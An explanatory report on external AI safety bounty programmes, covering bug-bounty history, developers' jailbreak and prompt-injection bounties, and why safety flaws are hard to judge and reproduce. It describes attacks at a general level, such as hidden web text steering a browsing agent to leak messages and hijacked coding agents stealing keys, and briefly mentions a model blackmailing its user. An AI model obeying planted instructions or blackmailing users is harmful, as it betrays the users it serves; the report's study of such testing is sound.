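# External safety bounty programmes for AI developers: why companies hesitate and how jointly designed schemes could work

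## What is an external safety bounty, and who can run one?

An external safety bounty is an offer of money, or something worth money, to people outside an AI company who find harmful or unintended behaviour in the company's systems. It is adapted from the bug bounty, a standing offer of payment for reports of security faults in software. A bug bounty might pay for the discovery of a way to read other users' account data, while a safety bounty might pay for the discovery of a prompt that gets a chatbot to explain how to make a weapon, even though the servers are working as intended. Such a prompt exposes a safety flaw, which is a condition or behaviour that lets an AI system break a stated or implied safety policy, whether or not anyone has been harmed yet.

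Companies that train and offer AI models ("developers" from here on) can run such bounties themselves, and several now do. A non-profit, a commercial bounty platform or a government can also offer prize money for flaws in models it does not own. An external challenge is a contest or bounty on developers' models that someone else organises. Both kinds grew out of a practice in software security and take most of their vocabulary and much of their procedure from it.

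### Bounties, red teams and audits

Patrick Levermore, who studied AI safety bounties in 2023 for the think tank Rethink Priorities, gave a working definition in which participants are drawn either from the public or from people who proved themselves in earlier contests. They earn rewards for the issues they find instead of a salary. They look for problems in the model's behaviour, while ordinary bug bounties cover attacks on the company's infrastructure.

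Red teaming means deliberately trying to make a system fail, usually with staff or invited experts whom the developer pays for their time. An audit is more formal. *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (Brundage, Avin and colleagues, 2020) describes it as a structured check of an organisation's conduct against principles, regulations or norms, and argues that outside auditors could examine confidential material on the public's behalf. The simplest arrangement is a vulnerability disclosure programme, which provides an address for reports and rules for sending them but pays no reward.

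| Arrangement | Who takes part | Who pays, and for what | Who sees the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vulnerability disclosure programme | Anyone who follows the rules | Nobody | The system's owner; later the public, if the policy allows |
| Bug bounty | The public or invited hackers | The software's owner, for each valid security fault | The owner and any platform it hires; sometimes the public after repair |
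| Safety bounty | The public or approved researchers | The host, for each valid safety flaw | The host and usually the developer; the public if the rules provide for it |
| Red teaming | Staff or invited experts | Usually the developer, for time worked | The developer, which may publish a summary |
| Third-party audit | An independent firm or body | Unsettled for AI: the audited company, the wider industry or taxpayers | The auditor and the company; the public if the auditor reports openly |

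Bounties and red teams can't always be told apart by who takes part, since some bounties admit only invited hunters and some red teams include outsiders. Payment by result is a more reliable way to identify a bounty. It also means that hunters risk working without being paid. Fewer than 1% of accounts on HackerOne, a commercial bounty platform, had ever earned a cash prize when Levermore wrote, while the top 22 hackers had each made more than $1 million. For *Bounty Everything*, Ellis and Stevens interviewed hackers who work this way and described them as gig workers, with the insecurity that implies.

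### How software vendors came to pay

*Filling gaps in trustworthy development of AI* (2021) notes that relations between software vendors and outside researchers were antagonistic at first. Researchers who probed a product without permission had reason to fear legal action, and some of them believed in publishing whatever they found. This "full disclosure" movement gathered around Bugtraq, a mailing list that opened in November 1993. Its supporters held that open discussion would get security holes fixed faster than secrecy would. Synack's *From subversives to CEOs* partly credits the movement for the first bounties, though Synack is a security vendor and its account may be biased.

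Paying turned out to suit both sides. The vendor got a private warning and time to repair the fault before the news came out, and the researcher got money and a lawful way to report. Prices stayed low for a long time. According to Popular Science's *How digital bounty hunters search for software bugs—and money*, the browser company Netscape was alone in offering rewards in the mid-1990s, and $500 remained roughly the industry standard until Google set a top prize of $1,337 in 2010. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, went to $3,000. Google answered with $31,337. (Both Google figures spell hacker slang for "elite".)

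Governments began running bug bounties later. The US Department of Defense ran the federal government's first, Hack the Pentagon, from 18 April to 12 May 2016. It gave hackers legal consent to attack its websites, which it could otherwise have sought to have them prosecuted for.

### One report's path through a bounty

Hack the Pentagon is unusually well documented, so it is a good place to follow a single report from start to finish.

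Before any hacker is involved, the host sets the scope, which is the list of systems and faults for which it will accept reports. The Department of Defense's *"Hack the Pentagon" Fact Sheet* (2016) lists five public-facing websites, including defense.gov. Everything else was off limits, and the organisers had an escalation procedure in case someone went outside the scope. The department's lawyers also had to settle whether it could pay bounties, what background checks participants needed, and whether government employees could receive bounties. These details come from *Identifying Security Vulnerabilities in Department of Defense Websites*, by the U.S. Digital Service, a technology team inside the federal government. It includes involving everyone affected early on among its lessons learned.

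A hunter who finds a fault then submits a report. A usable report describes the fault, its effect on the system, how severe the hunter thinks it is, and how someone else can reproduce it. The Pentagon received its first report 13 minutes after its bounty programme started.

Next comes triage, the work of checking, ranking and routing reports. Somebody has to repeat the hunter's steps to see whether the fault appears, and check whether it is within scope and whether another hunter has already reported it. The department had hired HackerOne to do this. The 1,410 registered participants submitted 1,189 reports, of which 138, or fewer than one in eight, were valid and unique. Any host who invites the public should expect to spend a lot of time reading invalid or duplicate reports.

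If a report is judged valid, the host rates its severity and pays accordingly. According to HackerOne's description of the process, which Levermore quotes, the host pays once the developers have confirmed the fault, without waiting for the repair. About half of the Pentagon's $150,000 went to hackers, an average of roughly $540 per valid fault. Claims Journal (2016) reported that one participant received the maximum of $15,000 for a batch of faults.

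Repair can then begin, and the Pentagon had a team ready to fix faults almost as they came in. A little more than a month after the pilot closed, Defense Secretary Ash Carter announced that the department had fixed all 138 faults. His remarks appear in the Belfer Center's *Pentagon's first bug bounty exceeded all expectations*.

Publication, if it happens, is the last step. The norm is coordinated disclosure, in which the researcher reports a fault privately and publishes after an agreed time for repair. One non-profit platform for website faults lets researchers publish 90 days after they file a report. Other hosts keep reports private indefinitely, so a researcher who wants credit for the work needs to know the host's policy before starting.

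### What the money buys

The Defense Department estimated that a comparable audit by an outside firm would have cost more than $1 million, against $150,000 for the pilot. The comparison is a bit generous to the pilot, because the $1 million is the department's own estimate and the $150,000 contract cost presumably excludes the salaries of the people who stood by to make the repairs.

*An Empirical Study of Vulnerability Rewards Programs* (Finifter, Akhawe and Wagner, 2013) examined three years of bounties for Google's Chrome and Mozilla's Firefox. Chrome's programme cost about $580,000 for 501 bounties, or roughly $1,160 each, and Firefox's cost about $570,000 for 190, or roughly $3,000 each. The difference fits the two designs, since Chrome paid little for most reports and a great deal for a few, while Firefox paid a fixed sum. Bounty hunters found 28% of the patched vulnerabilities listed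 in Chrome's security advisories over the period and 24% of those in Firefox's.

Bounty rewards cost $485 a day for Chrome and $658 a day for Firefox. A single developer on a browser security team would have cost about $500 a day, assuming, as the study did, a $100,000 salary plus 50% overhead. For about the cost of one employee, each vendor got around a quarter of its publicly listed fixes. According to Network Computing, the study concluded that bounties were between 2 and 100 times better value than full-time hires doing the same job. These figures cover only the rewards, not the pay of the staff who read the reports.

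Later work supports the general finding, but less precisely. Sridhar and Ng (2021) used a large proprietary dataset and statistical methods meant to separate cause from coincidence, and also found bounties cost-effective. Ng worked at HackerOne, which sells bounty programmes. *The Benefits of Vulnerability Discovery and Bug Bounty Programs* (2023), by Soodeh Atefi and four colleagues, studied the same two browsers again and described the benefits as hard to quantify. Counting faults gives equal weight to those an attacker would never have used and those an attacker was about to use. Atefi and colleagues recommended directing outside hunters towards the types of fault that attackers are likely to exploit.

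### The idea moves to AI

*The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence*, a 2018 report on threats from AI and ways to prevent them, raised the idea of AI bounties through three questions: whether existing bounties would extend to AI, whether AI vendors should offer rewards for exploits specific to AI, and whether a third party, such as a government, charity or philanthropic funder, could offer them where vendors were "unwilling or unable". For the last question, the report gives the example of popular machine-learning software that came out of open-source projects or universities, where there may be no company to pay a bounty. It gives no example of a vendor that is able but unwilling to pay, which is the more awkward case.

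Two years later Brundage and colleagues turned the second question into a recommendation that AI developers pilot "bias and safety bounties". They argued that people with no tie to a developer had too little incentive to look for such problems and no formal way to report them, so journalists and civil society groups ended up exposing biased systems in public. They acknowledged that someone would still have to set rates for flaws of different severity, decide how to judge entries and disclose findings promptly, and avoid rewarding the wrong kind of work. They also noted that too few bounty hunters might take part to give much assurance.

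They also saw that the software model would not fully apply to AI. Software bounties are mainly meant to get problems fixed, but they suggested that an AI bounty might be worth paying even for a problem with no ready fix, because users benefit from accurate documentation of a system's limits.

The first trials dealt with bias and other social harms. In July 2021, Twitter offered rewards to researchers who could identify biases in its image-cropping algorithm. The Social Science Research Council (2022) lists Twitter and the games company Rockstar Games among the firms that had extended bounties beyond security. In a 2022 study of bounties, the Algorithmic Justice League, a research and advocacy group, warned that an organisation needs the internal capacity to deal with the reports it receives.

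### The ChatGPT Feedback Contest

OpenAI ran the closest early equivalent of a safety bounty on a large language model, a contest open from 30 November to 31 December 2022. Entrants used ChatGPT's feedback form to report problematic outputs, such as harmful or untruthful answers. Anyone over 18 with a ChatGPT account could enter, except OpenAI's people and residents of a few excluded places.

The official rules in OpenAI's *ChatGPT Feedback Contest* (2022) provided for up to twenty prizes of $500 each, or $10,000 in total, all in OpenAI API credits rather than cash. Inquirer Technology's *How To Join ChatGPT Bug Bounty Program* (2023) reported a top reward of $20,000 for a separate programme, the bug bounty for security faults that OpenAI launched in April 2023.

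Three OpenAI employees judged the entries on three equally weighted criteria: whether the feedback helped OpenAI understand harms that could arise in real-world, non-adversarial conditions, whether it was novel or improved OpenAI's understanding of the system, and whether the entrant used the free-text box to suggest new ways for OpenAI to gather feedback from a wider set of people. These criteria are odd for a programme meant to find flaws, because someone who broke the model's safeguards with a new attack could expect to score well on the second but perhaps not on the others.

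OpenAI received about 1,500 entries, or one for every $7 of prize credit, and awarded all twenty prizes. Levermore reports that one unnamed researcher thought the entries supplied more examples of known kinds of failure but revealed no new ones. The researcher mainly blamed the contest's design, and would in future require each entrant to submit a set of examples that all point to one specific problem. Outsiders could not check this assessment, because OpenAI had not published the entries when Levermore wrote in 2023.

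The contest also took little staff time. OpenAI staff spent roughly two working days on the prize criteria and a few more on judging, between a tenth and a hundredth of the time that went into outside red teaming and auditing of GPT-4, the company's next major model. We can't learn much from a contest on that scale about what a well-funded bounty would find, but it does show how much a host controls. OpenAI wrote the criteria, supplied the judges and made their decisions final. It also took a perpetual licence to use every entry for its own business purposes and reserved the right to cancel the contest at its sole discretion.

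### Four possible hosts

Levermore compares four candidates for host, the body that runs a bounty. His comparison is based on interviews and only two AI precedents, Twitter's and OpenAI's, so it is closer to informed expectation than to a record of results.

A developer that runs its own bounty can talk directly with hunters and safely give some of them deeper access than the public has. Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic all have programmes of some kind, according to *FLARE-AI* (2026). The weakness is in how flaws are judged and publicised, because the people who judge a flaw's seriousness work for the company it would embarrass.

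An independent body, typically a non-profit, has no product to protect and can cover several developers' models in one programme. Levermore argues that safety is a public good and that much of the benefit of finding a flaw goes to people other than the host, so funding would probably come from philanthropy or the state. He also expects such a body to need more commitment from a developer than the developer's own programme would, because working with outsiders takes coordination that an in-house contest doesn't need.

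Bounty platforms such as HackerOne and Bugcrowd have the hunters, payment systems and triage staff, but they may know less about AI. They are also intermediaries that sell their services to the organisations under test. *The platformization of cybersecurity uncovering articulation work in bug bounty platforms* examines this business. Governments have a democratic mandate to decide how much risk is acceptable, and developers may trust them with access that they would refuse a charity. However, in 2023 Levermore thought governments would have less expertise in AI safety than either developers or independent researchers.

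A developer that hires a bounty platform still controls scope, prizes and publication, so hiring one does not by itself make a bounty external in the sense that matters to a reluctant company. Similarly, HackerOne received and sorted reports for the Pentagon's bounty, but the Pentagon chose the five websites and held the contract.

A developer can instead join a programme that somebody else runs. In one version Levermore sketches, an outside coordinator gathers a group of developers and pays for flaws found in any of their models. Each developer provides access to its models and possibly some money or expert advisers. It still has to fix the flaws in its own models, but it no longer decides alone what counts as a flaw, how serious it is or when the public hears of it, and its results may appear alongside those of its rivals.

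An outside host could also run a bounty without the developer's permission, since anyone can offer a prize for finding misbehaviour in a publicly available model. Hunters would then risk losing their accounts unless the developer offered a safe harbour, a promise not to sue or suspend researchers who test in good faith and follow stated rules. Levermore thought uninvited programmes could damage trust between organisers and developers. He advised organisers to seek developers' cooperation first, and to proceed alone only if a developer refused for reasons other than reasonable safety concerns. His preferred arrangement is close to a co-designed scheme, in which the host and developers agree on the scope, rules, judging and disclosure terms of an external challenge before launch.

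## What do AI developers already pay outsiders to find?

Developers choose which flaws their own bounties cover, so the rules are good evidence of how much outside scrutiny they will accept. In July 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on risks from advanced AI, compared the programmes of seven developers. Only Anthropic paid for universal jailbreaks. A jailbreak is an input that makes a model produce output its safeguards should block, and a universal jailbreak works across many forbidden requests. Google paid for several kinds of attack on its models but not for jailbreaks. Meta restricted its bounties to privacy and security. OpenAI had invited safety researchers to apply for early access to its models but had not announced any payment. The institute recorded no programme at xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, or at the Chinese developers DeepSeek and Zhipu AI.

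That comparison was soon out of date, because OpenAI began recruiting for a paid contest on biological risks a month later and opened a public safety bounty in March 2026. Bounties on the security of AI products are much more common. Bug Bounties (2026), an online guide for bounty hunters, reports that more than 1,100 HackerOne programmes cover AI features, up 270% in a year. The figure deserves some caution because the guide has no named author, and a programme can cover an AI feature without paying for safety flaws.

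### OpenAI's public bounty

OpenAI has widened the scope of its bounties since 2023. The security bounty it launched that April did not cover model safety problems. BestHub's *OpenAI Launches $20K Bug Bounty* explains that the company excluded them because it did not regard them as discrete, fixable bugs. *Introducing the OpenAI Safety Bug Bounty program* (OpenAI, 2026), dated 25 March, announced a second programme for abuse and safety risks that do not qualify as security vulnerabilities. Both programmes run on Bugcrowd. OpenAI's safety and security teams triage the reports and may move them between programmes.

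The new programme mostly covers agents, AI systems that act on a user's behalf, for instance by browsing the web. The best-defined category is third-party prompt injection, in which an attacker plants text in material that an agent will read, and the agent follows the attacker's instructions instead of the user's. For example, a web page might contain hidden text telling a browsing agent to send the user's private messages to a stranger. OpenAI pays for reports of such an attack if it can trick a victim's agent into taking a harmful action or leaking sensitive information at least 50% of the time.

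OpenAI also accepts reports of its agents carrying out disallowed actions on OpenAI's own website at scale. Any other harmful action by an agent can qualify if the report shows plausible and material harm. The programme also covers leaks of proprietary information, including model outputs that reveal proprietary details about how the model reasons, and ways to get around account controls, such as evading a ban or defeating the checks that block automated use. These last two categories protect the company at least as much as its users.

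General jailbreaks are out of scope. OpenAI's examples are getting a model to use rude language or to return information that anyone could find with a search engine. Jailbreaks that yield dangerous information are harder to dismiss, and OpenAI handles those through private campaigns. It will also consider flaws outside its listed categories if they offer a direct path to user harm and come with "actionable, discrete remediation steps". This is a milder form of the 2023 objection, because OpenAI will now pay for a safety flaw but would still like the hunter to be able to say how to fix it.

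*The potential value of AI safety bug bounty programs*, a June 2026 post on the Effective Altruism Forum, calls the 50% threshold far too high and treats it as applying to every submission. The launch announcement applies it only to third-party prompt injection and the resulting data theft. The programme's detailed rules, as the post quotes them, are also less strict, accepting "partial or probabilistic exploits" with a high impact if the researcher can show that the result was not a fluke. An attack that works one time in five would fail the announcement's test but might qualify under the detailed rules. The criticism that the threshold is too high still holds, because an attacker who can keep trying may need only one success.

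OpenAI pays up to $7,500 for safety reports, according to Briefly's *OpenAI Launches Bug Bounty Program for Abuse and Safety Risks*, a digest of SecurityWeek's coverage. To earn the maximum, a report must describe a severe, consistently reproducible problem and recommend clear steps for dealing with it.

OpenAI pays far more for security faults. Its *Security on the path to AGI* raised the top award from $20,000 to $100,000. Help Net Security's *OpenAI raises top bug bounty payout to $172,000 with bonuses* (2026) reported that in November 2026 the company added bonuses that could take an exceptional finding to about $172,000. Punto Informatico's *OpenAI aumenta i premi per la scoperta delle vulnerabilità* explains the calculation. The $100,000 base is multiplied by 1.30 if the flaw is in a recent feature and by 1.15 if the report is of high quality. A top-tier loyalty bonus, which the total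 implies is also a multiplier of 1.15, brings the award to $171,925. Clubic's *Jusqu'à 172 000 dollars pour découvrir une faille dans ChatGPT* notes that this is OpenAI's worked example, not a sum it has paid.

Maximum rewards can mislead readers about what hunters usually earn. According to Punto Informatico, OpenAI paid the security firm Parameter Labs $5,000, before the increase, for a flaw that let an attacker read private chats. Even so, a maximum reward more than 20 times higher for security than for safety gives skilled hunters an obvious reason to spend time on security.

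### Six rewards

The same June 2026 post reported that OpenAI's safety programme had rewarded only six vulnerabilities and that the average payout over the previous three months was $250, the minimum. However, the post says the programme started in July 2025, eight months before OpenAI announced it. A private trial might explain the gap, although the announcement mentions none. The start date matters because six awards in about eleven months would be a much slower rate than six in about three.

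The count itself is plausible. DIGIT, a technology news site, checked Bugcrowd a few days after the March launch and found two rewarded vulnerabilities, with an average payout of $500. The security programme, which had been running since April 2023, had rewarded 417 by then, with an average payout of $590.95 over the previous three months.

If no award is smaller than $250, and awards in the three months before the June post averaged exactly $250, then OpenAI paid the minimum every time in that period. The two early awards must then have fallen outside it, which leaves at most four inside. On this reading, the programme had paid about $2,000 in all, at a time when OpenAI was offering $25,000 for a single biological jailbreak.

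OpenAI may have made so few awards because its systems are already robust, which the post considers the most likely explanation. Too few people may also know about the programme or bother to take part. The post also suggests, without evidence, that OpenAI may interpret its rules narrowly to save money. The number of submissions would help to distinguish between these explanations. Six awards from thirty reports would suggest a lack of participants, while six from several thousand would suggest that the cause was the rules, the quality of the reports or the triage. OpenAI does not publish its accepted and rejected cases with reasons, so outsiders cannot check how it applies the rules.

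Narrow rules probably account for at least some of it. The post notes that many people already look for jailbreaks for fun and share them on social media, so a programme that excludes most jailbreaks rejects the flaw that amateurs are most likely to report. There is also some reason to doubt that agent hijacks are rare across the industry. ThreatCluster's *AI vendors' response to security flaws* describes how researchers hijacked agents from Anthropic, Google and Microsoft that work with the code-hosting service GitHub, and used them to steal access keys. All three companies paid the researchers, but none of the agents belonged to OpenAI, so the case is little evidence of how robust OpenAI's products are.

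### Private bounties for universal jailbreaks

OpenAI and Anthropic both pay their largest safety rewards for universal jailbreaks, and both do so behind closed doors.

By August 2024, Anthropic was already running an invitation-only bounty on its released models. That month it offered up to $15,000 for universal jailbreaks against a safety system it had not yet deployed. The bounty targeted high-risk areas such as chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Participants received early access so that Anthropic could learn about weaknesses before the public used the system.

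The next round tested Constitutional Classifiers, filters that follow a written list of principles about what content to allow. Anthropic's *Testing our safety defenses with a new bug bounty program* (2025) announced rewards of up to $25,000 for a verified universal jailbreak of an unreleased version of the classifiers running on Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The round closed on 18 May 2025, and four days later Anthropic moved the participants to a new bounty on Claude Opus 4. Anthropic wanted outsiders to stress-test the safeguards it was preparing to meet AI Safety Level 3, a standard in its own policy for more capable models.

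By March 2026 this had become a standing programme with a top reward of $35,000. Under the terms in Anthropic's *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* (2026), researchers apply, and those accepted are invited through HackerOne. Anthropic gives them free access to a copy of its latest model with the live classifiers attached, and a set of harmful biological questions. They look for one general jailbreak technique that gets detailed answers across the set, and can submit a report at any time. Anthropic scores the answers for detail and accuracy against an internal rubric and pays on a sliding scale. It has sole discretion to decide whether a jailbreak reveals enough harmful information to count.

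All participants sign a non-disclosure agreement. They may say that the programme exists and that they take part in it, but without permission they may not disclose the questions, details of the classifiers, the names of other participants or any jailbreak they find, even after Anthropic has fixed it. Anthropic may store, use and publish everything they submit, indefinitely. Some of this secrecy is easy to defend, since publishing a working jailbreak for biological weapons information would be dangerous. The ban on discussing fixed jailbreaks is harder to justify on those grounds, and it prevents outsiders from checking how Anthropic responded.

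OpenAI also moved from contests to a standing programme, with different prize rules. Its *GPT-5 Bio Bug Bounty Program* (2025) set ten biological and chemical safety questions and took applications from 25 August to 15 September 2025. The first person to find a single prompt that answered all ten from a clean chat, without triggering moderation, would win $25,000. The first team to do so with several prompts would win $10,000. In April 2026, the *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026) reduced the test to five questions, restricted it to the Codex desktop application, and kept the $25,000 prize. On 9 July 2026, OpenAI turned that contest into an ongoing private programme and doubled the reward for a universal jailbreak to $50,000.

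OpenAI's earlier contests reserved their main prize for the first complete solution, whereas Anthropic offers a reward for each novel universal jailbreak. A single prize for the first solution caps the host's costs, but it gives participants little reason to keep looking once someone else has won. OpenAI may also pay smaller amounts for partial successes. Participants must apply, meet OpenAI's eligibility criteria and sign a non-disclosure agreement, according to NDTV's *OpenAI Doubles Bounty Reward To $50,000 In Safety Push*.

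Anthropic has since extended the idea to hacking. *Anthropic Cyber Jailbreak Bug Bounty & Severity Framework* (2026), a July post on the Spanish security blog El lado del mal, describes a HackerOne bounty for jailbreaks that unlock a model's ability to attack software. Anthropic grades each jailbreak partly on how well known it already is, how easily someone could turn it into an automated tool, and whether it works for one prompt, one type of prompt or anything the user asks afterwards. This is closer to how software vendors rate security faults than to a prize for answering every question on a list, and it lets the company value jailbreaks that are not universal.

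### Google, Microsoft and Meta

Google pays up to $20,000 for reports of the most serious category of AI flaw in its most important products. According to the June 2026 post, its top priorities are leaks of sensitive user data and "rogue actions", in which an AI system does something with a clear harmful effect on security. For example, an attacker might send a calendar invitation that causes the recipient's assistant to take an action the recipient didn't want. Google also pays for reports of convincing phishing attacks carried out through its AI systems, theft of a model's complete parameters, and attacks that let one user manipulate or block another user's AI service.

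Google does not reward reports of jailbreaks or hallucinations (false statements that a model presents as fact). *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features* (Piao, Li and Woods, 2025), a study of AI companies' disclosure policies, reports Google's explanation that a jailbreak only "impacts a user's own session" and that full mitigation may be infeasible. The first reason makes sense for ordinary software security, where the usual worry is that one person will attack another's account. It is less convincing for dangerous information, because someone who jailbreaks a chatbot to get help with a weapon could harm people outside the session.

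Microsoft has a separate severity table for vulnerabilities in AI systems and made more AI-related changes to its policy than any other company Piao and colleagues tracked. Most of them refined how it evaluates and prices reports. One type of flaw listed in its rules is an input that produces a "deterministic, but highly unexpected output". Bug Bounties says Microsoft has extended its original Bing Chat bounty to all versions of Copilot, its AI assistant.

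Piao and colleagues class Meta as one of nine "active supporters" of AI vulnerability reports, along with Google, Microsoft and Anthropic. The Future of Life Institute describes Meta's bounties as limited to privacy and security issues, such as extracting a model's training data. Both descriptions can be right, because Piao and colleagues assessed whether a company gives researchers clear rules for AI reports, and a company can do that while paying only for a narrow set of flaws.

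In the table below, the OpenAI and Anthropic entries come mostly from the companies' own pages, and the Google entry comes from the June 2026 post. The entries for Microsoft, Meta, xAI and the Chinese developers come from the two 2025 surveys, and those companies may have changed their terms since. A dash means that a term is unclear from these sources.

| Developer, programme and date of terms | Pays for | Excludes | Top reward | Who can take part | Confidentiality and published results |
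|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Safety Bug Bounty, March 2026 | Agent hijacks and harmful agent actions; leaks of company information; evasion of account controls | General jailbreaks | $7,500 | The public, through Bugcrowd | Award count and average payout published; no reasoned list of decisions |
| OpenAI, Bio Bounty, July 2026 | Universal jailbreaks on a set biosafety challenge | Other safety flaws | $50,000 | Approved applicants | Non-disclosure agreement |
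| Anthropic, Model Safety Bug Bounty, March 2026 | Universal jailbreaks that give detailed answers to biological questions | Narrow jailbreaks; security faults, which have their own channel | $35,000 | Approved applicants | Non-disclosure agreement; findings need Anthropic's consent |
| Google, AI rewards, June 2026 | Rogue actions, data leaks, phishing, model theft, attacks across accounts | Jailbreaks, hallucinations | $20,000 | The public | — |
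| Microsoft, AI bounties, 2025 | Specified vulnerabilities in AI systems | — | — | — | — |
| Meta, bug bounty, July 2025 | Privacy and security faults, including extraction of training data | Other safety flaws | — | — | — |
| xAI, DeepSeek and Zhipu AI, July 2025 | No programme recorded | | | | |

### What 264 vendors say they will accept

Piao and colleagues show how typical these companies are. They identified 264 companies by taking the market analyst Gartner's lists of AI products in nine categories and removing duplicates. The companies range from model developers to firms that sell AI applications or the tools for building them. They then searched websites and bounty platforms for each company's rules on reporting vulnerabilities and found 168 policies.

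About 40% of the companies ran a bug bounty, and another 16% accepted reports without paying for them. Some gave only a contact address, and 36% had no public channel. Only 48 companies, or 18%, mentioned AI vulnerabilities in their policies. The researchers split the AI-related text of those policies into 422 passages and coded them by theme. Two researchers independently coded the same sample of 100 passages and agreed closely (Cohen's kappa was 0.816, where 1 is perfect agreement).

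Vendors were much more willing to accept some kinds of flaw than others. Policies that described an AI flaw by the security goal it violated, such as unauthorised access to data, put it in scope 91% of the time. Few policies mention any one named type of flaw, so the figures for those types are based on small numbers.

| Type of flaw | Policies accepting it | Policies excluding it | Share accepting |
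|---|---|---|---|
| Model extraction (copying a model or its parameters) | 9 | 1 | 90% |
| Prompt injection | 10 | 4 | 71% |
| Harmful or insecure output | 10 | 12 | 45% |
| Jailbreaking | 3 | 8 | 27% |
| Hallucination | 1 | 6 | 14% |

The most commonly accepted flaw in this table, model extraction, threatens the vendor's own intellectual property. Among vendors that gave reasons for excluding a flaw, eight cited a lack of demonstrable impact and seven said the behaviour was expected. Five cited poor reproducibility, four considered the risk low, and two said they could not patch the problem.

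Of 33 bounties with public reward information for AI vulnerabilities, 20 paid the same as for traditional vulnerabilities, nine paid more than for most traditional vulnerabilities of similar severity, and four paid less. None offered more for an AI vulnerability than for the most serious traditional one. Policies that mentioned AI were also more likely to include a safe harbour (67%, compared with 18% of the rest). This may have little to do with AI itself, because the companies with the most developed policies were also the most likely to mention it.

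The researchers compared the policies with 320 incidents from the AI Incident Database, a public collection of AI failures. Toxic content and false or misleading information made up 47% of the incidents, but vendors often exclude these kinds of flaw. The database depends heavily on press coverage, which probably favours visible failures over quiet security breaches, so the real gap between the policies and the incidents may be smaller.

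A company's written policy does not always match how it handles reports. Cursor, which makes a coding assistant, did not mention AI vulnerabilities in its policy but had patched a prompt injection that let an attacker run code. The data also stop in August 2025, before OpenAI opened its public safety bounty. OpenAI was then telling researchers that model security issues did not suit bounties because they could not be "fixed directly".

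### Scrutiny on the companies' terms

Developers that run bounties set their own rules, and they are most open to reports of flaws that resemble security faults. Typically, someone attacks a user or the company, the bounty hunter can reproduce the attack, and an engineer can address it. Developers also pay outsiders to search for universal jailbreaks in a few areas where misuse could be catastrophic, but they choose the searchers and the questions, judge the answers, and keep the findings private.

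Much of what worries AI safety researchers fits neither pattern. The June 2026 post proposes that developers pay for evidence of harmful scheming, such as a model blackmailing its user. OpenAI's category for other harmful agent actions might cover that, if the hunter could show plausible and material harm. Under any of these programmes, a hunter would find it harder to get paid for reporting a subtler tendency to deceive that has no identifiable victim and no obvious fix.

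Programmes open to the public are also becoming harder to manage. In *Google's Open-Source Bug Bounty Program Has A Big AI Problem*, Garland (2026) writes that technology companies have complained of a flood of poorly researched, AI-generated reports. Clubic notes that the open-source project curl ended its bounty in January 2026 after a run of unreliable reports, many written with AI. Companies that choose their testers can avoid most of these problems. Alongside its new security rewards, OpenAI announced that researchers from Cathedral Systems, a specialist firm, would work with OpenAI staff to test the company's defences.

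Confidentiality rules follow a similar division. Under OpenAI's 2023 security rules, as BestHub summarises them, a hunter had to keep a fault secret until the company authorised disclosure, which it typically did within 90 days. Anthropic sets no such timetable for universal jailbreaks, and testers cannot tell anyone what they found unless it agrees. It has accepted a good deal of outside testing on these terms, including attacks on safeguards it had not yet released.

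## Why are AI safety flaws harder to judge and fix than software bugs?

An open-ended safety bounty commits a developer to paying for flaws it hasn't thought of yet. Before paying, somebody has to decide whether an output breaks a policy, reproduce it and rate its severity. Afterwards, somebody has to fix the flaw. In vendors' policies, Piao and colleagues found reasons for excluding AI flaws that match these four steps quite well. Each reason reflects a real technical difficulty, although it is also convenient for a company that would rather not pay.

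### Deciding whether an output breaks a policy

Flaws in a general-purpose language model are harder to judge than software bugs because the model has no comparable specification of what it should do. If a program lets one user read another's messages, that is clearly a bug. *To Err is AI* (McGregor, Ettinger and colleagues, 2024) describes how 495 hackers at the DEF CON security conference tested OLMo, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI. A panel drawn from the institute and its safety partner judged 200 reports. The institute first needed a new model card, a document stating what the model is for and how well it performs, because hackers can't show that a model violates its purpose until somebody has written that purpose down.

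According to its model card, OLMo supported all common uses, which one participant took to include legal advice. OLMo readily gave legal advice, some of it wrong. The institute had disclaimed that use in another document, which participants had not seen, so whether this was a flaw depended on which document counted as the policy. The panel changed the card to rule out legal advice.

Most submissions tried to get harmful outputs past the model's safeguards, and these were often harder to judge. Some answers were harmful only if the user had bad intentions, and refusing would have been wrong for everyone else. Some content, such as certain depictions of religious figures, is illegal or taboo in one culture and celebrated in another. The panel consulted legal experts and had to work out whether particular chemical formulas described dangerous substances. McGregor and colleagues think they could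 handle every report partly because the hackers had similar backgrounds and submitted similar reports. A developer that invites the general public should expect more varied reports.

Several experts consulted for *Effective Mitigations for Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI* (2024) also thought that bounties might work less well for subjective or value-laden problems. This is a good reason not to promise payment for anything "harmful", but a weaker reason to refuse bounties for behaviour that a developer's own policy clearly forbids.

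### Reproducing a rare failure

Language models usually generate text partly at random, so a prompt that works once may fail the next time. For third-party prompt injection, OpenAI excludes attacks that work less than 50% of the time.

An attack that succeeds in 1% of independent attempts fails the 50% rule, but the chance of at least one success in *n* attempts is 1 − 0.99ⁿ, which is about 63% for 100 attempts and over 99.99% for 1,000. Someone with a script can make 1,000 attempts. With prompt injection, the attacker may not have to repeat anything, because every agent that reads the planted text is a new attempt. If 1,000 agents read it, about ten will follow its instructions.

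This calculation can overstate the danger. Attempts may not be independent, and a developer may suspend an account that keeps sending suspicious requests. The attacker also has to recognise a success, which is easy when stolen data arrives but much harder when the output is one plausible recipe among 99 wrong ones.

Rare failures also take more work for the developer to verify. A tester who wants a 95% chance of seeing a real flaw at least once needs five attempts if it appears half the time, and 299 if it appears 1% of the time. A person or a grading program then has to check all 299 outputs. If none of them is harmful, the tester still can't be sure that the report was false.

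Hunters can also find rare failures by luck. Suppose a hunter tries 1,000 unrelated prompts, each with a one-in-1,000 chance of producing a bad answer. The hunter has about a 63% chance of getting at least one bad answer, and could submit that prompt as a new attack technique. To judge the claim, the developer needs to know about the other 999 prompts. The DEF CON organisers solved this by recording every prompt and output, which stopped participants from presenting only their successes.

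The panel there at first rejected single failures, because one bad output might be a known kind of error rather than evidence of a systematic flaw. When this frustrated participants, it introduced $50 awards for interesting single prompts and kept $500 for demonstrations of more general failure. Participants then realised they could mass-produce single jailbreaks at $50 each, so the panel stopped paying for those by the end of the first day. One security engineer, annoyed by both decisions, went on to build more systematic cases and earned $2,350. McGregor and colleagues still recommend small, limited awards for single failures, because the engineer would probably have given up without them.

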